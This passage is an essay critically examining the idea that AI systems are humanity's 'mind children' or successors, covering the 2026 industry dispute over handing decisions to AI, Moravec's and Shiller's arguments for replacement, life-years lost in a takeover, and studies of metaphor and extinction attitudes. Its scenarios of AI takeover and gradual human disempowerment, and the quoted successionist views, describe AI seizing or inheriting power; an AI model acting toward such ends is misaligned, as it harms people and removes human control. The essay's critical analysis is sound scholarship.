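Hinton's proposal resembles Moravec's, since both men want machines with a deep wish to look after people. Moravec listed self-sacrificing mothers among his natural models for robots that enjoy bondage. Schwitzgebel and Garza might find a mother less demeaning than a butler, since they count dying for one's children among the sacrifices that people rightly admire. They would presumably still ask whether the AI had any chance to develop other values. Human mothers don't choose their maternal feelings either,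 but most can look forward to their children no longer needing them, whereas Hinton's machines would look after people who always needed them.

### The dispute of November 2026

A mother makes most decisions for her baby, and in November 2026 AI companies argued publicly about how many decisions AI should make for people. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and often should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, saying it makes sense for people to drive much less once the cars are clearly safer than human drivers.

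Mills also cited remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases." Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they decide less well. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that we should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

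Amodei replied the same day. Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he called it absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that even if an autocracy made decisions more efficiently, this would not justify giving up self-determination. He distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rivals of using phrases like "human control and agency" without changing what they build. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Suleyman agreed with him. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks. Axios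 stood by its story.

None of the people whom Mills and Castro quote calls AI a child or a parent. Elon Musk expects humans to become "like pet Labradors", and an old Anthropic slide described a utopia ruled by a "god in a box". Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, cited the Book of Genesis to argue that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, not robots. Teslo (2026) criticised the idea of a handover in *Handing over humanity*, two weeks before the Axios story. She wrote about parents, but she meant the parents of human children, who need a future. Family language was more common among people who study the welfare of AI. Ford went to a conference on the subject in Berkeley in September, where a major question was whether AIs should be our tools, servants, children or successors.

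In family life, the closest parallel to a handover is probably an adult child taking charge of an ageing parent's affairs. A father can give his daughter power of attorney, decide what it covers and cancel it while his mind is sound. Without his consent, she normally has to convince a court that he can no longer manage. If she took over his bank account because she was better with money, she would be breaking the law even if she invested the money well. Her greater ability may be a good reason for him to ask for her help, but it doesn't give her authority over him.

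This fits Amodei's distinction fairly well. A father who lets his daughter drive him to the doctor hasn't put her in charge of his life. But he may hand over more and more tasks, and the right to take them back is of little use if he no longer understands what he has handed over. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. People could then keep every legal right to take decisions back from AI without knowing which ones to take back.

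## What is lost when successors replace living people

In October 1995 Wired published *Superhumanism*, Charles Platt's profile of Hans Moravec. Platt told him that people would enjoy their helpful robots only until the robots broke free, became far more intelligent than their makers and brought about our demise. Moravec replied that he didn't consider it a demise. He said the robots would be a continuation of us, and would no more mean our extinction than "a new generation of children" means the extinction of the adults before it.

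Adults usually live for decades after having children, and the children are human too, so having children doesn't drive humans extinct. Moravec's forecast has neither feature. He expected the orphaned robots in space to multiply, turn the materials around them into machinery for thinking and eventually want the Earth as well. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," he said, though he thought the takeover would be "swift and painless". A painless takeover would still differ from an ordinary change of generations, as it would if the young people of a town painlessly killed everyone over forty.

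In *Mind Children*, Moravec pictured the human race "swept away by the tide of cultural change", but he also argued that very little need be lost, because the machines could remember almost everything about us. He told Platt that they could even re-create human civilisation, atom by atom, by tracing events backwards in time. This would take few of their resources, and data compression would let them drop "the redundant stuff that isn't important". In the long run, he said, robots were much more likely to resurrect us than our biological children were.

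A film of a dead man doesn't give his widow her husband back or give him another year of life. A re-creation that thinks and feels would be much more than a film, but it might be a copy rather than the same person, as Torres argues about uploads. We can also only hope that machines would re-create us. Moravec thought they would be interested in us as we are in the origins of life, but biologists who study those origins feel no duty to bring the first cells back. If machines did restore people to life, that would be a reason to value the resurrection, whoever carried it out.

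### Ordinary generations and four possible futures

People accept and often welcome the change of generations because of how it normally happens. Parents live out their own lives. They overlap with their children for decades, so they can teach them, quarrel with them and see how they turn out. Someone usually looks after them in old age. Most families can continue if they want to, and no one kills the old to make room for the young. Not everyone gets all of this, but more people now do. In 1995, only 17% of the world's deaths were of people aged 80 or more, but by the late 2050s more than half will be, according to the United Nations.

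The world could pass to AI in several ways. In a violent takeover, AI systems kill most or all people. In a gradual loss of power, which Kulveit and colleagues fear, human work, votes and money count for less each decade, even though nobody attacks anyone. In a voluntary decline, people have fewer and fewer children while AI systems take over what they used to do. In coexistence, humans and AIs both carry on, whichever of them has more power.

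| What makes generational change tolerable | Violent takeover | Gradual loss of power | Voluntary decline in births | Coexistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents live out their lives | No | Probably, while someone provides for them | Yes | Yes |
| Generations overlap | Hardly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Someone cares for the old | No | Only if those in power choose to | Yes, if machines do the work | Yes, if people keep enough resources |
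| Most family lines can continue | No | Uncertain | Yes, but people choose to end them | Yes |
| No one kills the old to make room | No | Yes, though people might die of neglect | Yes | Yes |

Moravec's comparison of AI to children fails on every row for a violent takeover. It fits coexistence best, but humans survive in that case, so they don't need consolation about extinction.

How well the comparison fits a gradual loss of power depends on arrangements people would have to make in advance. Moravec's tax-funded retirement, which would begin at birth, is one example. Platt objected that the robot-run companies might cheat and that the rules against cheating might fail too. Moravec agreed that the system was unstable and said everything would depend on how people set it up. Old people today rarely depend on a single arrangement. They may have savings, a state pension and children who are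 fond of them, and if one fails they can fall back on the others.

Moravec also told Platt that the change wouldn't be forced on anyone, since people would buy each better robot only if they wanted it, though moments earlier he had said that progress "is inflicted on people", as evolution is. The market gives people less choice than he suggests. A woman who buys a robot to clean her house hasn't agreed that her grandchildren should have no say in how the world is run, and she couldn't prevent that by refusing to buy one if her neighbours all did.

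### Five kinds of loss

People who ask whether replacement would be a great harm may have different losses in mind. One is the years of life people would lose by dying early. Others are the end of family lines and the end of humankind. People might also lose control over their future, and the world might lose whatever makes it valuable, such as happiness, love or understanding.

Any of these can happen without most of the others. A plague could kill half the world's people without ending humankind. Worldwide infertility would end every family line, and eventually humankind, without killing anyone. Benevolent machines might make every important decision while people lived long and happy lives. And humans might survive for a million years in a world so miserable that hardly anything in it was worth having.

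The comparison between AI successors and a new human generation is most persuasive about loss of control. Older people lose control to younger ones as they retire from running companies and their share of the vote shrinks, and most come to accept it. The comparison is least persuasive about early death, because ordinary generational change does not require anyone to die early.

### Early deaths

Even if AI systems were our descendants in every sense, their victims would still have lost years of life. In 1882 Elmer Palmer, a sixteen-year-old in New York State, poisoned his grandfather, who had left him most of his estate and might have been about to change his will. Nobody disputed that Elmer was his grandson or that the will named him, but in 1889 the state's highest court refused to let him inherit because no one should profit from his own crime. Being a grandson gave Elmer no right to kill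 for his inheritance, and most people would think it made the murder worse.

If everyone alive died at once in an AI takeover, the toll would equal about 130 years of deaths at the present rate. A takeover can still seem similar to ordinary mortality because so many people die each year. Statistics Times' *Demographics of World* (2026) puts the world's population at 8.30 billion. Its *World death and birth rate* (2026), which uses United Nations projections, puts deaths in 2026 at about 63.6 million, or 174,000 a day, and births at about 132.5 million.

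Years of life are a better measure of the loss from a takeover than deaths, because a takeover changes when people die. Everyone now alive will die eventually, so over the next 120 years or so, the number of deaths among them would be almost the same with or without a takeover. That makes Moravec's reply tempting, since parents die whatever their children do.

Life expectancy at birth is about 73.8 years, and roughly half of the people alive are under 31, so people alive today probably have a little over 40 years left on average. The table uses 40. For people who die in an ordinary year, it uses 20 as the average number of years they would otherwise have lived, which is probably too high because most of them are old.

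| | Deaths | Assumed years lost per death | Life-years lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deaths in 2026 | 63.6 million | 20 | 1.3 billion |
| Everyone now alive dies at once | 8.3 billion | 40 | 332 billion |

On these figures, people would lose about 260 times as many years of life in a sudden end as in a year of ordinary deaths. Even if the victims of a takeover had only 30 years left on average, and those who die in an ordinary year lost 25, the ratio would still be more than 150. The loss would vary widely with age. A woman of ninety might lose three or four years, and a child of five about seventy.

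Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has written about the dangers of superintelligence since the 1990s, argues that the risk of developing it can be worth taking because people will otherwise die anyway. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing it to risky surgery for a fatal condition. Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist, and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Suppose people have 40 years left without superintelligence, and that it would either kill them at once or let them live another 1,000 years. If *p* is the probability that it kills them, they can expect 1,000(1 − *p*) years, which is more than 40 as long as *p* is below 96%.

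Those numbers are only an illustration, and someone who cares more about seeing their children grow up than about living for a tenth century would accept much less risk. A patient also chooses surgery for herself, whereas one company could take this gamble for everyone. But Bostrom's reasoning doesn't support Moravec's. In Bostrom's analogy, the patient's death is the worst outcome and the risk is acceptable only because the operation might save her, so the operation would still fail if she died and a healthier person took her place.

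### Family lines and the end of humankind

If people chose to stop having children, humankind could end without anyone dying early. The philosopher Derek Shiller argues carefully for this kind of ending in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017).

Shiller starts from a common view about harm. Suppose we burn a lot of coal for a small gain, and people two centuries from now have much worse lives as a result. Our choice also affects who meets whom and when they have children, so the people who suffer would never have existed if we had chosen differently. Our choice therefore isn't worse for them, yet most people still think it is wrong. Shiller infers that what matters is how well off future people are, whoever they turn out to be. He sees no good reason to condemn making the future worse while denying that we should make it much better when we would give up comparatively little to do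 so.

He assumes that we will be able to build artificial minds with any morally relevant feature of natural minds, including consciousness, and that it will be fairly easy to leave out ageing, cruelty and hopeless desires. The land, energy and materials that now support human lives could then support better artificial lives. He concludes that once this is possible, we should engineer our own extinction, which he calls "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species".

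Shiller rejects using force against people's wishes, and his proposal would not require anyone to commit suicide. People could have artificial children instead of human ones, or each human generation could be much smaller than the last. He leaves open whether we would have a strict obligation to do this, and allows that a right to reproductive autonomy may let people have human children anyway. He also thinks we could keep a token number of humans in small communities for diversity.

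He considers several objections. One is that struggle and imperfection make life worthwhile. He answers that it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans had exactly the right amount of misery, and that designers could give artificial creatures whatever limits were good for them, including gambling problems or bad luck in love. Another objection is that we could improve humans instead. He replies that building a good mind from scratch is probably easier than repairing one that evolved for survival, and that humans would still need a lot of farmland. He adds that designers could make artificial creatures more varied than humans are.

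Although Shiller often calls these creatures our progeny, his argument doesn't depend on their being descended from us. He thinks it morally irrelevant that they are made of silicon and aren't born in the usual way. In a footnote, he finds it about as plausible that we should replace all animal life on Earth for the same reason, though the machines wouldn't be descended from the animals they replaced. By the same reasoning, a population of happier aliens that needed our land would have an equal claim to it.

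Shiller's condition that we should lose little is hard to meet. Many people want children or grandchildren more than almost anything else, and Scheffler's infertility scenario suggests that even people without children might lose heart if no more humans were born. Shiller answers that the last humans need not despair, because they would have one another and their artificial progeny for company. That might satisfy some people, but Shiller can't know in advance that it would satisfy most.

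A voluntary decline is also slow and easy to interrupt. IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century* reports that the United Nations expects the world's population to peak this century, but dying out would take much longer. If every woman had one child on average, each generation would be about half the size of the one before, and the population would take around 33 generations, or 900 years, to fall from 8.3 billion to one. If a million people kept having large families and doubled their numbers every twenty years, as Hanson says the Amish do, they would pass 8.3 billion in about 260 years. For humanity to die out, someone would have to persuade or force every such group to stop having large families, and Shiller rules out force. His token communities would raise the same problem, since somebody would have to keep them small.

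Shiller accepts that it is "very reasonable" to think we could never know whether we had created artificial minds. If machines that felt nothing replaced all people, no one would be left to correct the mistake. Waiting for better evidence would leave the choice open, but it would delay the benefits if the machines did have better lives. Shiller says that sceptics may read his argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions.

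Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, a political philosopher, asks whom extinction would wrong. She uses contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject. A person can reject a rule only because of what it would do to someone. In 2017 she considered four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, bring pain or death to existing people, and cause them psychological trauma. She argued that under contractualism only the last two reasons count, because they are harms to existing people.

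Finneron-Burns would therefore have almost no objection to a voluntary decline that distressed nobody. But on her view Moravec's takeover would be wrong even if it were painless, because death counts against it as well as pain. She and Shiller both see less wrong with human extinction than most people do, but neither excuses killing people to bring it about.

The philosopher Johann Frick, also writing in 2017, agreed that we have no duty to create happy people for their own sake, but thought we still have reason to keep humanity going. He held that humanity has value in itself and that the fitting response to that value is to preserve humanity. Someone who values a language in this way would be sorry to see it die out even if all its speakers had happily switched to another. On Frick's view, the peaceful extinction Shiller described would be a loss even if nobody suffered and the successors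 had wonderful lives.

Frick and Finneron-Burns both assume that people who never exist have no claim to be created. Other philosophers reject this, and Derek Parfit argued that causing someone to exist can benefit that person. If possible people have such claims, preventing billions of human lives could be a serious wrong. But conscious AIs that nobody has built yet would presumably have them too, so this doesn't show that the future should go to humans.

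Frick's argument also leaves room for a successor, depending on what "humanity" means. Finneron-Burns (2024), in *‘Humanity’*, observes that philosophers who discuss extinction use the word in many ways. No machine can continue humanity if the word means a biological species. But if it means a long conversation in which each generation answers the one before, an AI that took up our arguments and stories might carry it on, and cultural descent would then matter a good deal. This is where the comparison with descendants is most useful in the extinction debate. Even so, a successor could reduce only the loss from the end of humankind, not the loss to people who died early.

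In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, the philosopher John Danaher argues that our lives have more meaning if human-like lives go on after we die, and that artificial beings could help provide this "collective afterlife". This gives people a reason to create artificial offspring, and perhaps to be glad of them if an asteroid were about to end human life anyway. It doesn't follow that anyone should remove the human generations who could provide the same afterlife.

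### Control and experience

Ending human control is a different proposal from ending human experience, which would leave no human being to enjoy or suffer anything. People could still live in a world run by AIs. The executives who argued in November 2026 about handing decisions to AI were arguing about control, and none proposed that people should disappear. Shiller, by contrast, wants humans to choose their own extinction, so they would need to stay in control long enough to make that choice.

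What people would lose by losing control depends on what control means. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They focus more on whether people can do what they want than on whether people can command other things. A farmer who can't cook, they note, will go hungry even after a great harvest. By this definition, people might keep control of what matters to them without controlling AI systems, but they might also lose it because AI disrupted their lives, even if no AI gained control of anything. People can lose control over only some matters, and some people can lose it while others don't.

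Chin and colleagues also describe three ways AI might disempower people, drawn from the philosopher Adam Bales. In domination, AI systems exercise power over humans. In incapacitation, they undermine people's ability to get what they want. In disenfranchisement, they play the key part in deciding humanity's future. The comparison with generations makes only disenfranchisement look ordinary, because something like it happens to every generation as younger people come to decide what the world will be like. Domination and incapacitation are not a normal part of growing old. A retired man no longer decides where his company is going, but he still decides what to have for breakfast and can call the police if his daughter steals from him.

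Replacement by AIs would differ from the succession of human generations, in which nearly everyone gets a turn at holding power. Young adults have little power, gain more in middle age and give it up later. If AIs permanently took over the decisions that shape the future, a girl born in 2100 would never get a turn. She might still have an excellent life, and some people would think the exchange worth making.

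Control also protects people against the other losses. People who keep the power to stop an AI system that is harming them can hand over a task and take it back if things go badly. Without that power, they depend on the goodwill of whatever is in charge to live out their lives or have grandchildren. Losing control could therefore be very dangerous even if it caused no harm for a long time.

### What would make a successor's world valuable

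Moravec had a low opinion of what would be lost. He asked Platt whether we really want "more millennia of the same old human soap opera", and said people had already played out most of the interesting plots in human relationships. Human life might look that way to a bored spectator, but it can be worth living even if nobody finds it original. A couple getting married don't care that billions of others have done it before them, and a man whose brother is dying isn't comforted to hear that the same thing has happened to many other people.

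Scott Alexander's essay for Astral Codex Ten is more specific about what a successor would need, and sketches a good future and a bad one. In the good one, humans and AIs live together peacefully for a while, some merge, and the AIs eventually settle the galaxy. Humans stay on Earth or die out, perhaps because they preferred robot lovers to real relationships. The AIs have politics, monuments and art, though people might understand the art no better than a caveman would understand *Ulysses*. In the bad future, an unconscious machine built to make paperclips kills everyone and turns the galaxy, including all records of human history, into paperclips. Alexander thinks the default outcome lies between the two.

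AIs could be our descendants in both stories, since people build the paperclip machine too. The stories differ in whether anyone in the successor's world is conscious and whether anything there is worth being conscious of. Alexander isn't sure that highly capable AIs would be conscious. If consciousness comes with any information processing, anything clever enough to outcompete us will probably have it. But it might come with only a few kinds of processing, and evolution may have produced one that engineers won't.

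He would find AI successors easier to accept if they were clearly separate individuals. Millions of copies of models such as GPT are already running, but he is unsure whether many copies working together would be more like a nation or a hive mind. He also doubts that every kind of curiosity would last. Even an AI built only to make paperclips would need physics, so some form of science would survive. But music may be an accidental by-product of how human brains work, and art may depend on people's wish to impress one another, so anyone who trained an AI ruthlessly for a single goal could lose both without noticing.

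Some people hope to avoid the problem by merging with AI, so that the successors would be transformed humans instead of newly built machines. Alexander doesn't expect this to happen by default. He compares it to implanting swords in people's arms, which surgeons could have done but which would have been a terrible idea. For about ten years after a computer beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat the program alone, but now the human adds nothing. Alexander expects that by the time merging is technically possible, a merged mind will be weaker than an AI by itself.

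None of this would excuse successors for killing people. In Alexander's thought experiment, the aliens in the fleet are conscious individuals full of hopes and dreams, and he still wants humans to defeat them. A worthwhile future for the successors can make up for some of what the world would otherwise lose, but the people they killed would not share it. Alexander also thinks that making a successor we could be proud of takes the same work as making one we could trust with decisions about humanity's fate. If he is right, people who hope for a worthy successor have as much reason as anyone to avoid building AI carelessly.

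### How likely a takeover is and how bad it would be

Hanson's 2023 essay in Quillette argues that AIs are unlikely to kill us and that, because they are our descendants, fighting them is a mistake. These are separate claims, though they are easy to confuse.

For the first claim, he argues that innovation consists mostly of many small gains, so economies and technologies have grown at fairly steady and predictable rates. For example, people predicted decades ahead when computers would beat humans at chess. He thought in 2023 that AIs were still at least decades from being able to replace people in most job tasks, and much further from being able to overwhelm all of humanity and every other AI at once. Most AIs were only tools, and developers monitored the rest. He concluded that a sudden explosion in ability combined with a sudden willingness to kill was only a logical possibility.

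Hanson's forecasts are evidence about probability. They don't show that people would be wrong to resist a takeover that was under way, just as an airline's excellent safety record doesn't show that passengers should be calm in a crash. If *p* is the probability that AI kills everyone and *L* is what would be lost, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. The forecasts concern *p*, and his argument from descent would have to show that *L* is smaller.

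With the earlier figures, even a 1% chance of everyone's death would mean an expected loss of 3.3 billion years of life, more than twice the loss from a year of ordinary deaths. Calling the AIs that killed us our descendants would not change that number. If Hanson showed that the chance is nearer one in a million, the expected loss would be smaller and we would have good reason to worry less, whether or not AIs are related to us.

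Hanson could be wrong about the pace of AI progress and still be right about descent, or the reverse. AI has advanced quickly since 2023, which makes forecasts of slow and predictable progress less reassuring than they were then. An error about pace would not weaken his account of descent, but that account would still give people no reason to let an AI kill them. If he is right about the pace, people might have decades of peaceful coexistence in which to decide how much power to give AI, and they could still reasonably refuse to be displaced.

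Critics can make the opposite mistake of treating the size of the loss as evidence that it is likely. With 332 billion years of life at stake, even a small probability matters, but estimating that probability still requires evidence about what AI systems can do, what they would try to do and who could stop them.

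## Whether calling AI a child changes people's judgments

Calling AI a descendant might make people think replacing humans with it is less harmful, but it doesn't reduce the harm. In 2012, Robin Hanson swapped "AI" for "descendant" in a warning about machines that destroy what we value. The warning sounds odder with the new word, perhaps because the word exposes a prejudice, as Hanson thought, or because readers picture somebody's grandchildren and find them hard to fear.

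A metaphor encourages people to apply what they know about one thing to another. People know that parents are proud of their children, owe them care and hope to die before them, so calling AI our child can easily make them think of pride, duty and continuity. Other features of AI have no obvious match in family life. Children rarely kill their parents, so the word "child" doesn't bring to mind the people AI might kill. Couples usually decide to have a baby, but most people never agreed to the creation of superintelligence. Companies also own AI systems and sell monthly access to them, which parents don't do with children.

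Calling AI a child might change what people expect, for example by leading them to assume that the AIs will be kind or that everyone will live out their lives. Or people might expect the same events but mind them less, because the family comparison makes them seem natural. A fuller description of the future would correct a mistaken expectation, but it wouldn't help someone who already has the facts right.

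### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known evidence that a metaphor can change opinions on policy concerns crime. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a paragraph about rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. The crime figures were the same for everyone, but half the students read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting it. Asked what Addison should do, 74% of the students who had read about a beast favoured enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, over social reform, compared with 56% of those who had read about a virus. Only 3% pointed to the metaphor as the part of the report that had influenced them most, and the great majority pointed to the statistics.

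In a second experiment, the two reports differed by a single word, and the gap was still 71% to 54%. The gap disappeared when people instead gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report that contained neither word. In another experiment, people were asked which aspect of the problem they would investigate, and 40% of the beast group chose the police or prisons, against 22% of the virus group. The metaphor had no effect when it came in the report's last sentence instead of its first. Thibodeau and Boroditsky infer that a metaphor shapes how people interpret whatever they read after it. If the same holds for AI, Minsky's reassurance that "they will be our children" comes too late to shape how people read his article, since it appears only in the last paragraph. Hanson used "Mind Children" in a title, where it could affect how people read the text that follows.

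In Thibodeau and Boroditsky's *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), people chose from a list of measures against crime, and the metaphor used for crime still affected their choices. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) followed up that study in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* and did not find the effect. They added a neutral version, "Crime is a problem", and versions without other suggestive words such as "ravaging" and "succumbed". In two of their four experiments, they also asked people for their preferences before giving them anything to read.

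The metaphor made no detectable difference in any of the four experiments, which had 253 participants in the Netherlands and 259, 252 and 1,026 in the United States. Steen and colleagues made the last experiment large because the others could easily have missed a small effect. They scored people from 0, for choosing two reform measures, to 2, for choosing two enforcement measures. The averages in the large experiment were 1.05 for the beast, 1.09 for the virus and 1.10 for the problem, so the beast group was, if anything, slightly less inclined to choose enforcement. Reading about crime mattered more than the metaphor. Whichever version people read, it raised the average from 1.16 to 1.44 in the Dutch experiment and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the first American one.

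In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), Thibodeau and Boroditsky report that public opinion on crime had shifted, but that the metaphors still influenced people after accounting for this shift. Though the findings are disputed, I think one word can sometimes shift opinions but often doesn't, and nobody can yet reliably predict when it will.

The results may not apply to AI. People know that crime isn't really a virus, but Hanson means "descendant" literally and gives reasons for it. If his readers change their minds, his argument may be the cause rather than the word.

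### What the public means by "child"

For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues asked about 12,000 Americans between May 2023 and August 2024 to complete the phrase "AI is like". They found 20 common kinds of metaphor. Comparisons with a child made up 4% of the answers (419), the same share as comparisons with a mirror. Tools and brains each accounted for 10%, and thieves for 0.5%. The child comparison became more common over the period, and people aged 18 to 37 used it more than older people did.

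These people often meant something quite different from Moravec, who saw AI as an heir. One wrote that AI "needs to learn, but is happy to provide output", and another that it absorbs and learns from those around it. They were describing a beginner, and someone can think of AI as a six-year-old struggling with homework without agreeing that it should inherit the Earth.

Cheng and colleagues also used language models to score each metaphor for warmth and competence. "Child" came eighth of the 20 for warmth. People who chose warmer and more competent metaphors tended to trust AI more and to be more willing to use it. "God" and "brain" were associated with greater trust and "thief" with less, but Cheng and colleagues don't single out "child". After allowing for demographics and use of AI, the kind of metaphor people chose explained only another 3% of the variation in trust. The survey also can't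 show whether metaphors affect trust, since people who already like a chatbot may choose kinder words for it. Trusting a chatbot is also very different from accepting that it should replace you.

### Experiments on descriptions of AI

An experiment can show whether a metaphor changes people's attitudes. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) had 260 people plan a trip with what they believed was a chatbot. Other people typed its replies without knowing which metaphor for the chatbot each participant had seen. The metaphors varied in warmth and competence. "Toddler," for example, suggested warmth but not much competence, and "shrewd executive" suggested the reverse.

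Participants rated the chatbot as more usable, and were keener to use it again, when the metaphor suggested low competence, even though the help was equally good. They also cooperated more willingly and talked for longer when the metaphor was warm. Khadpe and colleagues explain that people judge competence by contrast with what they expected, but tend to find the warmth they expect. In a further study, metaphors that suggested high competence made people more interested in trying a system.

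Comparing an AI to a toddler might make people too forgiving of its early mistakes, because people expect little of toddlers and give them credit for anything they do well. Moravec and Sutton, however, describe successors far more capable than their parents. Calling such a system our child might make it seem warmer, but it would do little to lower expectations of its abilities.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked 815 Americans for their opinions about AI's place in society before and after a reading session. Most read seven or eight pages about language models or the recommendation systems that companies use to suggest products and films. According to one version of the text on language models, nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and according to the other, nobody understands the mechanisms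 behind them.

When Hou and colleagues combined the results for both technologies, they found evidence on 12 of their 13 measures, including fear of losing control to AI, that the human terms made little or no difference. The evidence was inconclusive on the remaining measure, how good AI would be at teaching. An earlier experiment, *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), likewise found no overall effect of human terms on trust.

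Another 97 participants read articles about the catastrophic risks of AI. They came to see AI's effect on society as less positive and had less confidence in safety testing. The results on confidence in testing were about 37 times as likely if readers' views had changed as if they hadn't. So one session was long enough to change people's minds, but the content of the text mattered more than whether it used human terms. Even the articles about catastrophic risks didn't clearly make readers more worried about losing control.

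These results are weak evidence against a large effect of the word "descendant". Describing a model as thinking is different from describing it as a relative, and reading one text is different from hearing AI called a child for years. Hou and colleagues point out that even a small effect could matter if it reached enough people.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether calling AI a descendant changes how people judge AI replacing humans. Researchers could describe the same future to every reader, say one in which AI systems run the world in 2150 and no humans are left, but call the AIs "AI systems" for some readers, "our descendants" for others and "an alien intelligence" for the rest. They would then ask how bad this future is, how readers think the humans died and what they think the AIs care about. Answers to the last two questions would show whether the wording changed what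 readers expected or only how much they minded. If 70% of readers called the future bad under the neutral wording, about 360 readers per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 60% under another wording.

### How people judge extinction

Surveys on human extinction give some idea of the judgments that calling AI a child would have to change. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, found that 78% of 183 Americans thought extinction would be bad. They then asked larger groups to compare three outcomes, in which a catastrophe kills nobody, 80% of people or everyone. Most people ranked no deaths as best and everyone dying as worst. The researchers asked these people which step was worse, from no deaths to 80% or from 80% to everyone. The table shows how many chose the second step, which would make extinction uniquely bad.

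| What people read | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| It kills zebras instead | 44% | 35% |
| It makes people unable to have children instead | 47% | 29% |
| It kills people, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| It kills people, but survivors would go on to a very good future | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people think mainly about the victims unless something draws their attention elsewhere. The figures for sterilisation fit this, although the American figure wasn't clearly different from the one in the first row. If calling AI our child makes people think less about who dies, it distracts them from what most of them care about first. The last row shows that people also care about losing a good future, but in that experiment the future was a human one. The researchers didn't ask whether people would accept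 a wonderful future for machines as a substitute.

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent surveys in the United States and China. Between 66% and 70% of people said it would be bad if humans went extinct in the next hundred years, 7% to 9% said it would be good, and the rest said neither. Their main reasons were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who die. On average, people thought extinction would be bad even if nobody suffered. A successor that preserved human science and art might partly address the worry about progress, but it would not satisfy people who wanted to protect future humans.

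Researchers surveying people about AI and extinction have mostly asked how likely extinction is. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that 47.9% of Americans agreed in 2023 that AI is likely to cause human extinction. In 2021, 69% said AI might harm future generations of people, and 51% said it might harm them personally. Many respondents therefore saw AI as a danger to future generations rather than as one of humanity's descendants.

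*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from May and June 2026. 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% of all respondents named AI as one of their two most important issues. The title overstates the result, because someone can care about extinction and still put food prices and medical bills first. The earlier survey worded its question differently, so the lower figure in 2026 doesn't show that people have become less worried. No large survey seems to have included a question on whether it would be bad for AI to replace humanity, with or without the word "descendant".

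### Kulveit's explanation for the idea's appeal

Even if the comparison has little effect on the general public, it might appeal strongly to people who build AI. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), a LessWrong post, Jan Kulveit argues that successionist ideas spread because they relieve discomfort. Many people who are helping to speed up AI have heard the arguments that it could end in disaster, and they want to think of themselves as good people. Other sources of discomfort he lists are sadness at becoming obsolete, dread of a catastrophe, the wish to be on the right side of history and the belief that progress is usually good. He expects people to keep recombining old ideas until they find combinations that remove the tension by letting AI builders believe that they are heroes, that history is on their side and that the future will be good.

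Kulveit lists "AIs as our children" among the raw materials, and the comparison meets all three conditions rather well. It makes an engineer into a parent, presents succession as a normal part of life, and implies that something of ours will go on. He quotes Sutton as saying, "We don't treat our children as machines that must be controlled". Few people would dispute that about children, but it supports a conclusion about AI only if AI is like a child in the relevant way. A listener who agrees with the statement about children may not notice that assumption.

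Kulveit's explanation is plausible, but he gives no measurements to support it. He says the discomfort should be strongest among people closest to AI development. If so, they should describe AI as a child and heir more often than other people with similar knowledge do, but nobody seems to have checked. One reader replied that most successionists never feel the fear or sadness, because they take it for granted that progress is good. Another reader, who was sympathetic to AI successors, said he didn't work in AI and so lacked the motive Kulveit describes. Bryson and Kime suggest that makers identify with what they make, which would also explain the affection, without any guilt.

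Another reply raised the more serious objection that someone could write much the same post about AI safety. Believing that AI may kill everyone can also make a person feel like a hero with a rare insight and an urgent mission. One commenter on *The Memetics of AI Successionism* wondered whether a very high estimate of the danger might itself be comforting, since further bad news hurts less and failure no longer seems like one's own fault. Kulveit partly agreed, saying he had similar concerns about beliefs in doom and had made notes for a post about them.

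The same critic thought it bad form to explain opponents' psychology before answering their arguments. A nervous passenger may believe his plane is safe because he couldn't bear to board it otherwise, and the plane may well be safe. Likewise, a tired engineer who finds comfort in calling AI her child could be right. Kulveit says in the post he is setting aside whether successionist ideas are true, but he also calls them false and dangerous and lists some counterarguments in an appendix.

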